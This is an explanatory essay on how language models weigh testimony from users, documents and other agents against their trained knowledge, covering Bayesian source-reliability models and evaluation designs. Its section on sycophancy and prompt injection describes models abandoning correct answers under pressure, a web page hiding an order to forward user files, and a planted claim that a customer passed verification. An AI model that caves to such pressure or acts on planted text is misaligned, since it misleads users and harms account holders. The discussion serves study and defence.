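# Epistemic vigilance in language models: weighing another agent's testimony against what the model already knows

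## Epistemic vigilance and why a language model needs it

Epistemic vigilance is the capacity to judge how far to believe what others communicate. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) sets out the idea for human listeners, and *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents built on large language models. These models read a lot of text written by others, such as users' remarks, web pages, and reports from other AI agents working on the same task. Some of it contradicts what the model learned in training.

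A language model asked who runs Amazon Web Services might answer Andy Jassy, and another agent that has just searched the web might tell it that Matt Garman has been chief executive since June 2024. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of contradictory information in language processing, uses this pair of names to illustrate a clash between a model's memory and the text in front of it. Here the agent is right, and the model should change its answer. But if the agent had misread a page and named somebody who never held the post, its message would look much the same. The model would repeat that mistake if it always deferred to the agent, but if it never deferred, it would keep naming Jassy in the first case.

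Other agents make mistakes often enough to be a concern. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) cites a check by Ghareeb and colleagues of research proposals that a frontier model had drafted without grounding in the literature, which found that 44.5% of the references were fabricated. An agent that relayed such a proposal would be passing on testimony of very mixed quality, most of it in the same confident tone.

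### Testimony, memory and conflict

Testimony is a claim that reaches the model because a person, a document or another AI agent asserts it. Parametric knowledge is what the model can answer from its training, without relevant information in its input. It is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The context is the text the model receives when it answers, including the user's question and any accompanying documents or messages. The model adopts testimony when it gives the answer a source proposes in place of its own, which some papers call concession.

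A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between the context and parametric knowledge, as in the Garman case, or between two parts of the context. The second kind is common on the open web. Liu and Roth report a 2024 count in which 25% of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google returned conflicting evidence. Some conflicts are only apparent. For example, one text describes George Washington as the first American president and another describes him as a jazz trombonist born in 1907, but both are correct because they are about different men. The survey also covers disagreement inside a single model, where rewording a question changes the answer. This involves no testimony, but it matters for any test of vigilance because a model whose answer changes with the wording has no settled answer for a source to contradict.

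A conflict between the context and what a model learned in training doesn't show which is wrong. Often the conflict arises because the context contains newer information, and the model should then follow the context, but misinformation causes the same kind of conflict.

### Why communication needs a filter

A listener benefits from communication when the information is true and relevant, while a speaker benefits when the listener comes to think or act as she intends, whether or not her message is true. Their interests sometimes coincide, as when parents teach their own children, but they often diverge, and misinformation can then cancel the listener's gains or even leave him worse off. Since people nevertheless communicate all the time, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners calibrate their trust well enough to keep communication worthwhile for both sides. In *Speakers are honest because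 hearers are vigilant*, a reply to criticism from Kourken Michaelian, Sperber (2013) defends the further claim that speakers' honesty is itself largely an effect of hearers' vigilance. This is an evolutionary argument for why vigilance should exist, and experiments are needed to show how well it works.

Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with a great deal of trust. The 2010 paper compares it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because everyone pays some attention to everyone else. A listener who rejected all testimony would be as badly adjusted as one who accepted all of it, so vigilance involves accepting what is right as much as rejecting what is wrong.

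Content vigilance judges a claim by its plausibility, its consistency and its fit with what the listener knows. At the extremes the source hardly matters, because people accept a valid proof even from a liar, and nobody believes a trusted friend who says aloud that she is mute. Most claims fall between these extremes, and the listener has to test them against background beliefs, only a few of which he can consult. Sperber and colleagues propose that he uses the beliefs he already calls up to understand a remark. These are the beliefs that make the remark relevant, and they can also expose a contradiction with little extra effort. If you think that Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you that he is 22, you must doubt either what Lucy said or that Gil is a doctor, because you also know that medical training takes many years.

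Source vigilance means judging a claim by who makes it. A reliable informant is competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both depend on the topic and the occasion. For example, one may trust Joan about Japanese prints, but trust her less when she is selling one. Motivational vigilance is the part of source vigilance concerned with what the source intends and stands to gain. It demands more of the listener, because to suspect a lie he has to recognize that the speaker believes one thing and wants him to believe the opposite. Even so, by age four children can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information.

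Fine-grained judgements of this kind take effort, and people often rely on a general impression instead. When Willis and Todorov (2006) showed faces for a tenth of a second, participants' ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This shows that people form the impression quickly, but not whether it has any basis.

Sperber and colleagues regard deception as a larger danger than honest error. They argue that other people are mistaken no more often than we are, so a listener could trust the competence of others almost blindly and still benefit. This argument assumes that speaker and listener are similarly competent, which makes it weaker for a language model. A large model may be far better informed about chemistry than the user who contradicts it, but far less informed about last week's events than a simple search agent.

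When testimony contradicts a belief, the listener has to consider both the claim and its source. If the source seems unreliable, the listener can dismiss the claim, as most people would if a drunk in the street said there was a white elephant around the corner. If the source has authority and the belief is weak, the listener corrects the belief. For example, someone who guesses that a man is about 22 accepts his word that he is 29, because he should know his own age. The hard case is when the listener is confident in both the belief and the source. The listener must then revise either the belief or their trust in the source, and probability theory offers a standard for how much.

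A speaker who expects resistance can also argue for her claim. She then asks the listener to accept a conclusion because it follows from premises he already accepts, so her own standing hardly matters. A source with no credentials can legitimately change his mind with a good argument, but a bad argument can also change it if he doesn't notice the flaw.

### Whether people believe first and doubt later

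How vigilant people are is disputed. Descartes held that a person first understands an idea and then judges whether it is true. Spinoza held that understanding an idea already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes an extra step. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested the two accounts by interrupting people just as they learned whether a statement was true. If Spinoza was right, the interruption should make people mistake false statements for true ones more than it makes them mistake true statements for false ones.

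Thirty-five students read sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", which the experimenters presented as vocabulary from the Hopi language. The word "true" or "false" followed most sentences. On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button at once. In a later test, this interruption made little difference to how often students correctly identified true statements (55% without it, 58% with it), but it cut correct identification of false ones from 55% to 35%. Each student saw only two interrupted statements of each kind, so the percentages are rough. In the experiments in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), participants under mental load came to believe false information about a criminal defendant and used it when deciding the defendant's sentence.

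Gilbert and colleagues used nonsense words so that prior knowledge could not help students, who would have to depend on the signal word alone. This made the experiment clean, but it removed the prior knowledge that a knowledge conflict requires. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann point out that most of the evidence for the Spinozan model comes from fictitious facts of this sort. Sperber and colleagues add that nobody can infer anything from learning that a made-up word does not mean "star". When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran a similar experiment with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared.

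Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, reviews the experimental literature and argues that people are hard to fool. He concludes that they check messages against their background beliefs and adjust their trust to the source's competence and benevolence. Research on news supports him. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news (a standardised difference, Cohen's d, of 1.12). They were somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32). On these figures, people would gain more from accepting true news than from becoming more suspicious of false news.

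Vigilance toward a claim's source and vigilance toward its content can also lead to different judgments. In *Evaluating Information and Misinformation during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Vasilyeva, Smith and colleagues (2021) had 1,791 people in six countries rate medical claims from 1 to 5. The experimenters rotated each claim through six attributions, including a doctor, a religious leader and no source. True claims averaged 3.64 and false ones 2.44. Claims attributed to a doctor averaged 3.23, compared with 3.05 for claims without a source, and the researchers found no sign that the effect of the source depended on whether the claim was true. Deferring to doctors on medicine is sensible, but in this design a doctor's name carried no information about whether a claim was true, and it made false claims more credible too.

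The studies may disagree partly because they gave people different tasks. The news and pandemic studies told participants to judge accuracy, whereas Gilbert's studies distracted participants at the critical moment. Kubsch similarly argues that a task that asks readers to evaluate a claim cannot show whether they would have evaluated it unprompted. People may be good at telling true claims from false ones when asked to, but still accept many false claims when nobody asks.

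### What changes when the listener is a language model

If Sperber and colleagues are right, people bring relevant beliefs to mind as part of understanding a sentence. In a language model, by contrast, the message about Garman is in the context, but the name Jassy is there only if the model has already written it. Otherwise, the name exists only as a disposition of the parameters to produce that answer to that question. Whether reading the message activates the contrary fact, and whether the fact then affects the answer, are empirical questions that an analogy with people cannot settle.

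A model also learns about a source through text. It cannot see the source's face, and it has no memory of past dealings with the source unless a developer has provided one. The author of a message may claim to be a cardiologist, but that claim is itself testimony, and anyone can write it. Basta and colleagues treat a claim of expertise as weak evidence when the listener cannot verify it and the speaker has no established record. A developer can supply a stated record, a history of the source's past accuracy written into the context, but its value depends on who compiled it. Style is also an unreliable guide. Kubsch warns human readers that the fluent, confident prose of AI systems seems trustworthy whether or not it is, and a model that reads another model's output encounters the same polished prose.

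Training can also push a model to accept what it reads. Developers want models to use the documents they retrieve, because parametric knowledge goes out of date. Liu and Roth's survey includes a remedy for excessive reliance on memory from Longpre and colleagues (2021), who added training examples with substituted names, so that the memorised answer no longer matched the passage and the model had to use the passage to answer. A model trained this way should cope well with the message about Garman. But this training rewards the answer in the passage even when the passage is false, so it gives the model no practice in telling a correction from an error.

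### Sycophancy and prompt injection

Poor vigilance overlaps with sycophancy, a better-known weakness of language models. A sycophantic model tends to defer to the user's view even when the user is wrong. In earlier work that Basta and colleagues cite, just asking "Are you sure?" made ten models abandon correct answers. The question offers no rival answer and no reason, so it gives a vigilant listener little to weigh. Vigilance also applies to documents and other agents, and it can fail in the opposite direction. A model that never yields is not sycophantic, but nobody can correct it. Basta and colleagues therefore challenge each model both when it is right and when it is wrong. They separate discrimination (how much more readily a model adopts true corrections than false ones) from bias (its overall readiness to adopt corrections).

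In a prompt injection attack, a third party plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page with a hidden order to forward the user's files. The model fails if it obeys, because nobody with authority over it asked for that action. Testimony is a claim about the world rather than an instruction, and the model fails if it accepts a false claim or rejects a true one.

There is some evidence that believing and obeying are separate weaknesses in practice. Basta and colleagues also ran their seven models as customer-support agents, under a policy that allowed account changes only for verified users. Five of the seven never broke the policy, including some that readily gave up correct answers under pressure. The pressure came from users, so the result is not direct evidence about planted instructions, and the policy was a single, fairly clear-cut rule.

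The distinction blurs when an attacker plants a claim instead of a command. Suppose a support agent reads a document stating that the account holder passed verification an hour ago. The statement contains no instruction, so a defence that only strips out instructions would let it through. If the agent believed the claim, it could change the account while following its policy as it understood it.

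## How far a claim should move a listener who already has an answer

A support agent has some reason to believe a statement that a customer has passed verification, and a language model has some reason to believe a text that names Matt Garman where it expected Andy Jassy. The strength of that reason depends on how sure the listener was beforehand and how likely the source was to make the claim if it were false. Probability theory combines the two into a new degree of belief. Testers need such a standard to call one response gullible and another stubborn on any basis other than preference.

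### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question and puts the chance that it is wrong at 0.02. Another agent then contradicts it. A probability of 0.02 is the same as odds of 1 to 49, and Bayes' theorem tells the listener to multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the testimony is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(testimony | claim true) / P(testimony | claim false)

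If the agent would make this claim 90% of the time when it is true and 9% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 10. The new odds are 10 to 49, which raises the claim's probability from 0.02 to about 0.17. The listener should still reject it, because the claim is more likely true than false only if the ratio is above 49. A tester who sees only the final answer therefore can't tell whether the listener weighed the testimony correctly or ignored it.

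A source that says yes to everything confirms true and false claims alike, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its testimony should change nobody's belief. When the ratio is below 1, the testimony counts against the claim. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) gives the example of somebody we take to be a liar, whose word makes the opposite of what they say more likely.

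### When the source's reliability is uncertain too

A listener who has never dealt with a source doesn't know its likelihood ratio. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), Bovens and Hartmann proposed a way to reason about the claim and the source together, and their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) applies it to witnesses. They assume that a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one makes the claim with a fixed probability, a, whether or not it is true. The listener starts with a prior belief in the claim, h, and a degree of trust, r, the probability that the source is reliable. Before the report arrives, whether the claim is true is independent of whether the source is reliable. That leaves four possibilities, shown here with h = 0.02, r = 0.8 and a = 0.5.

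| Claim | Source | Probability beforehand | Chance of this report | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Reliable | hr | 1 | 0.016 |
| True | Unreliable | h(1 − r) | a | 0.002 |
| False | Reliable | (1 − h)r | 0 | 0 |
| False | Unreliable | (1 − h)(1 − r) | a | 0.098 |

The products add up to hr + a(1 − r), here 0.116, which is the total chance of hearing the claim. The new belief is the share of that total in which the claim is true, and the new trust is the share in which the source is reliable:

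belief after = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

trust after = hr / (hr + a(1 − r))

With the numbers in the table, belief rises from 0.02 to about 0.16 and trust falls from 0.8 to about 0.14. If the claim had been an even bet beforehand (h = 0.5), belief would have risen to 0.9 and trust would have stayed at 0.8. The report is equally strong evidence in both cases, with a likelihood ratio of 9, but to a listener who thought the claim very unlikely, an unreliable source explains the report better than a true claim does. Content vigilance and source vigilance are thus parts of one calculation, and it is fair for a listener to trust a speaker less after hearing an implausible claim.

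Trust falls when h is smaller than a and rises when h is larger, so an improbable claim doesn't always discredit its source. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, the prior probability that a given ticket won is 0.001, and a witness who was making up the winner would also name that ticket one time in 1,000. Because these probabilities are equal, trust stays at 0.8, and belief that the named ticket won rises from 0.001 to 0.8. McGrew (2025) draws the same distinction in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*: testimony to an outcome that is improbable only because it is specific doesn't lower the witness's credibility.

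For this reason a tester can't set *a* to 0.5 for every question, though that value suits a yes-or-no question. An agent naming a chief executive could give thousands of wrong names and is unlikely to give any particular one by accident, so an unexpected name deserves more belief than its prior suggests. But some errors are much more common than others. An agent relying on old web pages would often name the previous chief executive, and a salesman will praise his product whether or not it is good. In such cases *a* is high and the report is weak evidence.

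A listener's trust in the source also limits how far a strong message should move their belief. Hahn and colleagues plotted belief for a listener who starts at 0.5 and gives the source a 0.6 chance of being reliable. Belief levelled off short of certainty even as the likelihood ratio of the reported evidence rose to nearly ten trillion, because the source might have misreported the evidence.

### What a listener can learn about a source from its claims

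Real sources don't answer at random, but *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) defends the assumption that they do as a minimal picture of a stranger when the listener doesn't know how the stranger goes wrong. The assumption leaves out sources that are reliably wrong. Erik Olsson's alternative includes them, because his listener considers every degree of reliability from always right to always wrong.

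Merdes and colleagues tested both approaches in a simulation. A listener received ten reports about one claim from one source and revised both belief and trust after each report. They ran this 1,000 times for every combination of settings and compared the results with those of a listener whose trust stayed fixed at about two thirds. When the listeners began with no information about the claim, revising trust hardly improved accuracy. None of the listeners, including Olsson's, could detect a consistent liar, because a listener who starts with mild trust comes to believe the first lies and then counts later ones as confirmation.

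Olsson's listener did better against liars when it knew how often claims of that kind were true, but it still made large errors. When such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, the listeners that revised their trust relied so heavily on this knowledge that they almost ignored the reports. Checking a source's past claims against known outcomes avoids the problem. Judging the source by one's own beliefs instead can be no more accurate than those beliefs. For example, the fall in trust from 0.8 to 0.14 was justified only if the listener was right to give the claim a probability of 0.02.

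The simulated listeners also took a shortcut by using the result of each update as the starting point for the next, which makes the conclusion depend on the order of the reports. The correct method weighs all the reports together from the original h and r. Merdes and colleagues consider this unrealistic for people, who would have to remember every report. A language model with the whole exchange in its context has every report available, but it may not weigh them correctly.

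### Agreement between witnesses

If a second agent makes the same claim, also with a ratio of 10, and the two agents are independent, the ratios multiply. Odds of 1 to 49 become 100 to 49, and the probability rises from 0.02 to about 0.67, so the listener should change the answer. Bovens and Hartmann call witnesses independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning what one reported doesn't change the chance of any report from the other.

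If the second agent copied the first, it would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so its ratio is 1 and belief stays at 0.17. If there is an even chance that it copied, its ratio drops from 10 to about 1.7, and the two reports together raise belief only to 0.26. Reports can also lack independence when the agents have had no contact, for instance if both read the same mistaken page. Experiments can test whether people and language models notice this.

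Independent agreement can also rehabilitate a witness, which McGrew describes as giving back credibility that the witness lost by saying something improbable. In the table's example, the first report cut trust in its source from 0.8 to 0.14. If a second, independent and equally trusted source makes the same claim, that brings belief in the claim to 0.62 and trust in the first source back to 0.55.

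Bovens and Hartmann prove that, on their assumptions, a repeated report from the same source always adds some support, because a source that answered at random would sooner or later contradict itself. In the running example, though, repetition raises belief only to 0.26, while a report from a second source raises it to 0.62. Even this gain depends on the unreliable source choosing its answer afresh each time. A source with a fixed false belief would give the same answer every time, so its repetition would add no support. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau criticises the assumption of random answers and the account's narrow treatment of independence.

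Agreement on something odd can be more convincing than agreement on something ordinary. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of *Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses this under the name "too odd not to be true". If a witness with a 0.5 chance of being reliable names one of two equally likely suspects, belief in that person's guilt rises to 0.75, and a second, independent report naming the same person raises it to 0.9. With 100 equally likely suspects, one report raises it only to about 0.5, but two raise it to 0.99, because two people who were guessing would be unlikely to pick the same name out of 100.

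### What detail adds to a story

A story with more detail can't be more probable than the same story with less, because each added detail is another way for it to be false. If a company replaced its chief executive on a Tuesday after a quarrel, then it replaced its chief executive, but it could also have replaced her on another day or for another reason. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the more detailed version more probable the conjunction fallacy.

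But a listener may reasonably believe the main claim more firmly after a detailed report than after a bare one, because the detail can be evidence that the source had access to the facts. Suppose the agent in the table says it found its claim in the company's annual report, and quotes a sales figure from the report that the listener already knows is correct. Suppose also that an agent that had read the report would certainly quote the figure, while one that hadn't would guess it one time in 20. That cuts a from 0.5 to 0.025. Belief in the claim is then 0.77 instead of 0.16, and trust is 0.76 instead of 0.14.

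A detail that nobody can check has no such effect. If people inventing a story would include it about as often as it occurs in true stories, h and a shrink in the same proportion, and the main claim gains no support. If they would include it more often, because it sounds good, the main claim should lose support. *The Reliability of Witnesses and Testimony to the Miraculous*, by Lydia and Timothy McGrew, objects on similar grounds to an older formula of Condorcet's, which gives each witness a single reliability number. That number can't reflect such details, although they often matter most.

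### Whether people combine content and source this way

In the Bayesian calculation, the strength of a message and the reliability of its source multiply, so a good source should add more to some messages than to others. Hahn and colleagues tested for this in two experiments. In one, 97 sixth-form students read short dialogues in which, for example, a speaker called a drug safe because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects. He had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Students rated how convinced the other person should be. The number of experiments and the source each had a large effect. Fifty experiments and a good source together scored higher than the separate effects would predict, but this extra effect was much smaller.

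The other experiment measured how 120 undergraduates changed their own minds about an energy drink. The message cited test results, quoted athletes, or merely praised the bubbles, and it came from a consumer watchdog or a circular email. The source made a significant difference only when the message quoted athletes. The Bayesian account is consistent with this result, since a source can add little to a worthless message, and a strong message leaves belief less room to rise. But the account is also consistent with many other patterns, and the researchers found their rating scale too coarse to recover likelihood ratios. The results show that people consider the source and the content together, but not whether they give each the right weight.

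When experimenters draw coloured chips from a bag and ask people which of several bags it is, people change their estimates less than Bayes' theorem requires. Psychologists took this for a bias toward caution, but Hahn and colleagues suggest that participants may have doubted that the experimenter was drawing at random, and often the draws were not random. The same ambiguity affects any such test of a language model. A model that changes its answer less than the tester's formula predicts may be giving the testimony too little weight, or it may be treating the source as less reliable than the tester assumed.

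### How much the listener's own first answer counts

So far we have taken the listener's prior as given. Philosophers dispute how much weight a listener should give an answer it has worked out when an equally able adviser disagrees. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view. Under this view, if you thought beforehand that you and your friend were equally likely to be right in a disagreement, you should still think so once you disagree.

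Elga imagines that you and a friend watch the same horse race and name different winners. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right, then after a long series of such disagreements you could conclude that you were much the better judge, without ever learning which horses won. Elga finds this absurd, because you would only have compared your friend's opinions with your own.

An obvious objection to splitting the difference is that some answers are ridiculous. David Christensen, who also leans toward splitting the difference, describes two friends dividing a modest restaurant bill, where one calculates $28 each and the other $280. Elga replies that you should ask whom you would have expected beforehand to be right if the two of you disagreed and you found the other answer absurd. Most people would have expected to be right themselves in that case. But you can't count the disputed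 reasoning itself among the circumstances, because you would then be using your answer as evidence for itself.

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, thinks that the equal weight view gives too little weight to the original evidence. He imagines two people with the same evidence, which supports believing a claim to degree 0.2. One reads it correctly and arrives at 0.2, while the other misreads it and arrives at 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly accepts that the one who was right may have to move somewhat, but not as far as the one who was wrong, because the evidence still supports 0.2. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 0.3, but two overconfident peers arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. On the equal weight view, they should settle on 0.8, which makes an unsupported opinion reasonable just because they compared their answers.

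Weatherson (2013) argues in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that many able philosophers reject the equal weight view, so by its own rule anyone who holds it must become less confident in it.

Kelly's objection depends on the listener still having the evidence. He grants that splitting the difference may be right for people who have forgotten their evidence and kept only their level of confidence. A language model that recalls a fact from training is in much the same position, since it has an answer but not the documents from which it learned it. Elga's rule therefore looks reasonable for recalled facts. Kelly's objection applies when the model can redo a sum or reread a passage in its context, and a model that has confirmed its answer this way can rightly adjust its confidence less when another agent disagrees.

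In the simple case of a recalled fact, both sides can accept that the prior should match how often the listener is right. Elga lets the listener's confidence count among the circumstances of a disagreement. So if a model assigns 98% confidence to an answer, the tester should check how often its answers at that confidence have been right. Suppose 90% of them were. On a yes-or-no question, the rival answer then starts at a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.02, and testimony with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises it to 0.53. Changing the answer would look gullible to a tester who took the model's confidence at face value, but it is the better choice given the model's actual record.

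## Establishing what the model believes before it is contradicted

A model's change of answer is evidence of how it treats testimony only if it had a settled answer to begin with. A model that is guessing may change its answer even if nobody contradicts it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured a baseline for such changes in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models such as Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. On some trials, they then hid the model's answer and asked again without advice. Any change on those trials came from random sampling or the new wording, so only a higher rate of change on trials with advice could count as a response to the advice.

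Most researchers also try to find out beforehand which answers are settled.

### Asking, sampling and reading probabilities

The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it with nothing relevant in the context. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, with questions such as who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is, and told the model to include background supporting its answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts in Wikidata, GPT-4 was right 50.8% of the time, wrong 48.7%, and otherwise said it didn't know. The researchers discarded the "don't know" answers but kept the wrong ones, because false beliefs are stored in the parameters too and can also conflict with a document.

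To establish what a model already believes, researchers have to ask it before showing it the testimony. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) acknowledges that its protocol asks for the model's parametric answer while the retrieved text is already visible, so the answer isn't context-free. If the text names Matt Garman, the model may give his name as the answer it remembers.

A single reply doesn't show how firmly the model holds an answer. Language models pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the model takes the most probable word, and at higher temperatures its choices vary more. A tester can therefore sample several answers at a higher temperature and see whether they agree. But agreement among a few samples is a lenient test. If a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time, three samples will all match that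 answer about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

Where a developer exposes them, the tester can read the model's probabilities directly. Kumaran and colleagues took the raw scores, called logits, that the model assigned to the answers "a" and "b", and converted them into a confidence:

confidence in a = exp(x_a / τ) / (exp(x_a / τ) + exp(x_b / τ))

Here x_a and x_b are the two scores, and τ is a correction the researchers chose so that confidence would match accuracy. For Gemma 3 12B, the best value of τ was 3.3. If the scores differ by 3.3, the uncorrected formula (τ = 1) gives a confidence of 0.96, but the corrected one gives 0.73. Without the correction, the model would appear far more confident than its accuracy justified.

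In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) averaged the log probabilities of the words in each closed-book answer and found large gaps between this measure of confidence and accuracy. On questions about people's names, GPT-4o's answers had a mean probability of 0.85, but only 44.5% were right. On Olympic records it was underconfident, with a mean probability of 0.50 and 62.8% of answers right. The measure is a rough guide to belief because it partly reflects how predictable the wording is, and it was available for only three of the six models. For the others, a tester can sample several answers or ask the model how confident it is. Huang and colleagues (2025) used self-reported confidence as one of their signals, according to *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026).

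### Checking that the model holds to its answer

Xie and colleagues added two checks that don't need probabilities. First, they used a separate model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, to test whether the background text the tested model had written supported its answer. They checked 200 of these judgments by hand and found 99% correct. Second, they gave the tested model its own background text as evidence and asked the question again. A model with a firm belief should repeat its answer. The models mostly did, but the share of questions on which they didn't ranged from 0.7% for Llama2-70B on one dataset to 16.6% for Vicuna-33B on another. The researchers dropped those questions.

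These checks test whether an answer is coherent and firm, but a false answer can be both. When asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, ChatGPT named Martin Ransohoff and supported the answer with a fluent, detailed description of his career, but the producer was Otto Preminger.

In *Accurate but Not Humble*, a study of AI agents, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) used two other checks. For simple factual questions, they asked each question once in free form and once as multiple choice, and kept it only if the answers matched. GPT-5 gave matching answers to 50 of 100 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no usable answer in either format to any of its 500 questions, which left nothing to test. It answered 648 of 694 questions from another dataset in the same study, so the cause may be the question format rather than a lack of knowledge.

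For harder research questions, Sun and colleagues showed the model its own answer and asked whether it stood by it. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that normally require long web searches, GPT-5 answered 1,223 but stood by only 58 of its answers. Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B, a much smaller model, answered 1,050 and stood by 955, nearly all of them wrong. If only the answers each model stood by are kept, the two models would be compared on very different questions. The check also resembles the "Are you sure?" challenge that makes models abandon correct answers, so it may remove the answers a model gives up most easily. Those are the most important ones to include when testing whether a model yields.

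### What a screen for stable answers leaves out

Basta and colleagues use repeated sampling to establish what a model believes. They put about 1,860 questions on law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics to each of seven models, and collected one answer at temperature 0 and three at temperature 0.7. They kept a question only if all four answers agreed. Questions the model got right went into set A, where a simulated user later argued for a wrong answer, and questions it got wrong went into set B, where the user argued for the right one.

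The screen removed 14% of the usable questions for GPT-6 Luna Pro and 33% for Ministral 3 3B, the smallest model. As Basta and colleagues acknowledge, their results may not extend to questions on which a model is unsure. This limitation matters because testimony should count most on those questions. Testimony with a likelihood ratio of 10 is too weak to overturn an answer that a model holds with 98% certainty, but if the model is evenly divided between two answers, the same testimony should raise the probability of the one it supports from 0.5 to 0.91. A model could do well on questions it is sure about and still accept any suggestion when it is unsure.

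The screen also selects unusual errors. GPT-6 Luna Pro had 1,360 stable right answers and only 167 stable wrong ones, whereas Ministral 3 3B had 555 and 631. A strong model's set B consists of the few questions it gets wrong in the same way every time. These may be harder than the questions in its set A, or the answer key may be wrong for some of them.

### Letters, positions and outdated facts

A model can also choose the same letter consistently without having any belief about the answer, because it may have seen the benchmark question in training and memorised that the answer is C. To check for this, Basta and colleagues duplicated 30% of the multiple-choice questions with the options in a new order. No model's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 percentage points, which is evidence against widespread memorisation of letters. But gains on some questions offset losses on others. Ministral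 3 8B was right on one version and wrong on the other for about a quarter of the pairs, compared with 8% for the two GPT-6 models. Some of these questions would have failed the sampling check anyway, but others might have passed, because that check repeats a question with its options in the same order and so can't detect an answer that depends on the order.

Many models also favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes last. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found strong position effects in many of the 13 models they tested. They therefore presented every pair of options in both orders, so that a model that always chose the second option would show no preference overall.

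Clerical errors can also matter. Basta and colleagues' screening counted some right answers as wrong because of a difference in formatting. As a result, in 5.1% of the set B conversations, the user was pressing the model to adopt the answer it had already given. They found these conversations by comparing values and excluded them.

None of these checks detects an outdated belief. A model trained on old text might name Andy Jassy as the head of Amazon Web Services in every sample, with high probability and a coherent supporting text, even though he no longer runs it. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) treats such cases separately from those in which the model's memory is right, but a tester can't distinguish them by the model's confidence and so needs a current answer from another source.

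Sometimes the model has no memory of the fact. ClashEval includes 238 questions from Associated Press stories published in March 2024. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of them correctly without the article and 97.1% with it, so it was right to adopt what the article said.

### Facts that no model has learned

Schuster and colleagues avoided prior beliefs by asking about people, buildings and organisations that don't exist. They took 373 fictional entities from the NeoQA dataset and made altered copies that differed in one detail. For example, one table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and another as 14 August 1987. They also removed altered values that were proper names with their own Wikipedia articles, since a model might have learned about them.

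An invented fact can still seem more or less natural to a model, so the researchers checked whether models preferred the original details. With no source named, the 13 models chose the altered value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time. A model could also average near half by strongly favouring the original in some pairs and the altered version in others. Schuster and colleagues therefore measured the preference for each pair before naming any sources, and subtracted it from the preference measured after naming them. If a model gave the 1986 date a probability of 0.55 with no source and 0.75 when it was attributed to a civil registry, the registry's effect would be 0.20.

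This design suits questions about the source, because the model's knowledge can't interfere. But neither of Sarah Kim's birthdays is true, so the design can't show whether a model would keep a right answer or give up a wrong one. Gilbert's experiments on people had the same trade-off because they used nonsense words. Tests with real facts can show whether a model resists error and accepts correction, but their results depend on both the source and the strength of the model's memory, which varies from question to question. A model might defer to a government office about Sarah Kim but ignore it about the capital of France. A tester would need both designs to find that out.

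### Whether a confident model yields less

If a model weighs testimony against what it knows, it should adopt a rival answer less often when it is surer of its own. In ClashEval, an early test of this, Wu and colleagues altered the answers in reference documents, gave the documents to models, and grouped the questions by the probability of the model's answer without the document. In all six subject areas, the more probable that answer was, the less often the model followed the document. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At the steepest, the model followed the document 4.5 percentage points less often for each 10-point increase in the probability of its own answer.

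These slopes are gentle. If every document were equally strong evidence, a listener following Bayes' theorem would adopt all of them below some level of confidence and none above it. But ClashEval's documents ranged from slightly wrong to absurd, and the probabilities were poorly calibrated, either of which would flatten the slope. GPT-4 also followed documents less often, and its confidence made more difference, when prompted to use its own judgement than when prompted to rely strictly on the text. The slope therefore depends on what the model takes its task to be, as well as on how it weighs evidence.

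In a later experiment, Kumaran and colleagues also found that models were somewhat less likely to give in to contrary advice when they were confident in their first answer. The advice supposedly came from another language model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. Gemma 3 12B changed its mind on 32.5% of trials when the researchers hid its first answer, but on only 13.1% when they left it visible, even though its knowledge was the same in both cases. Part of what looks like firm belief in a conversation is therefore a tendency to stay consistent with an earlier answer the model can still see.

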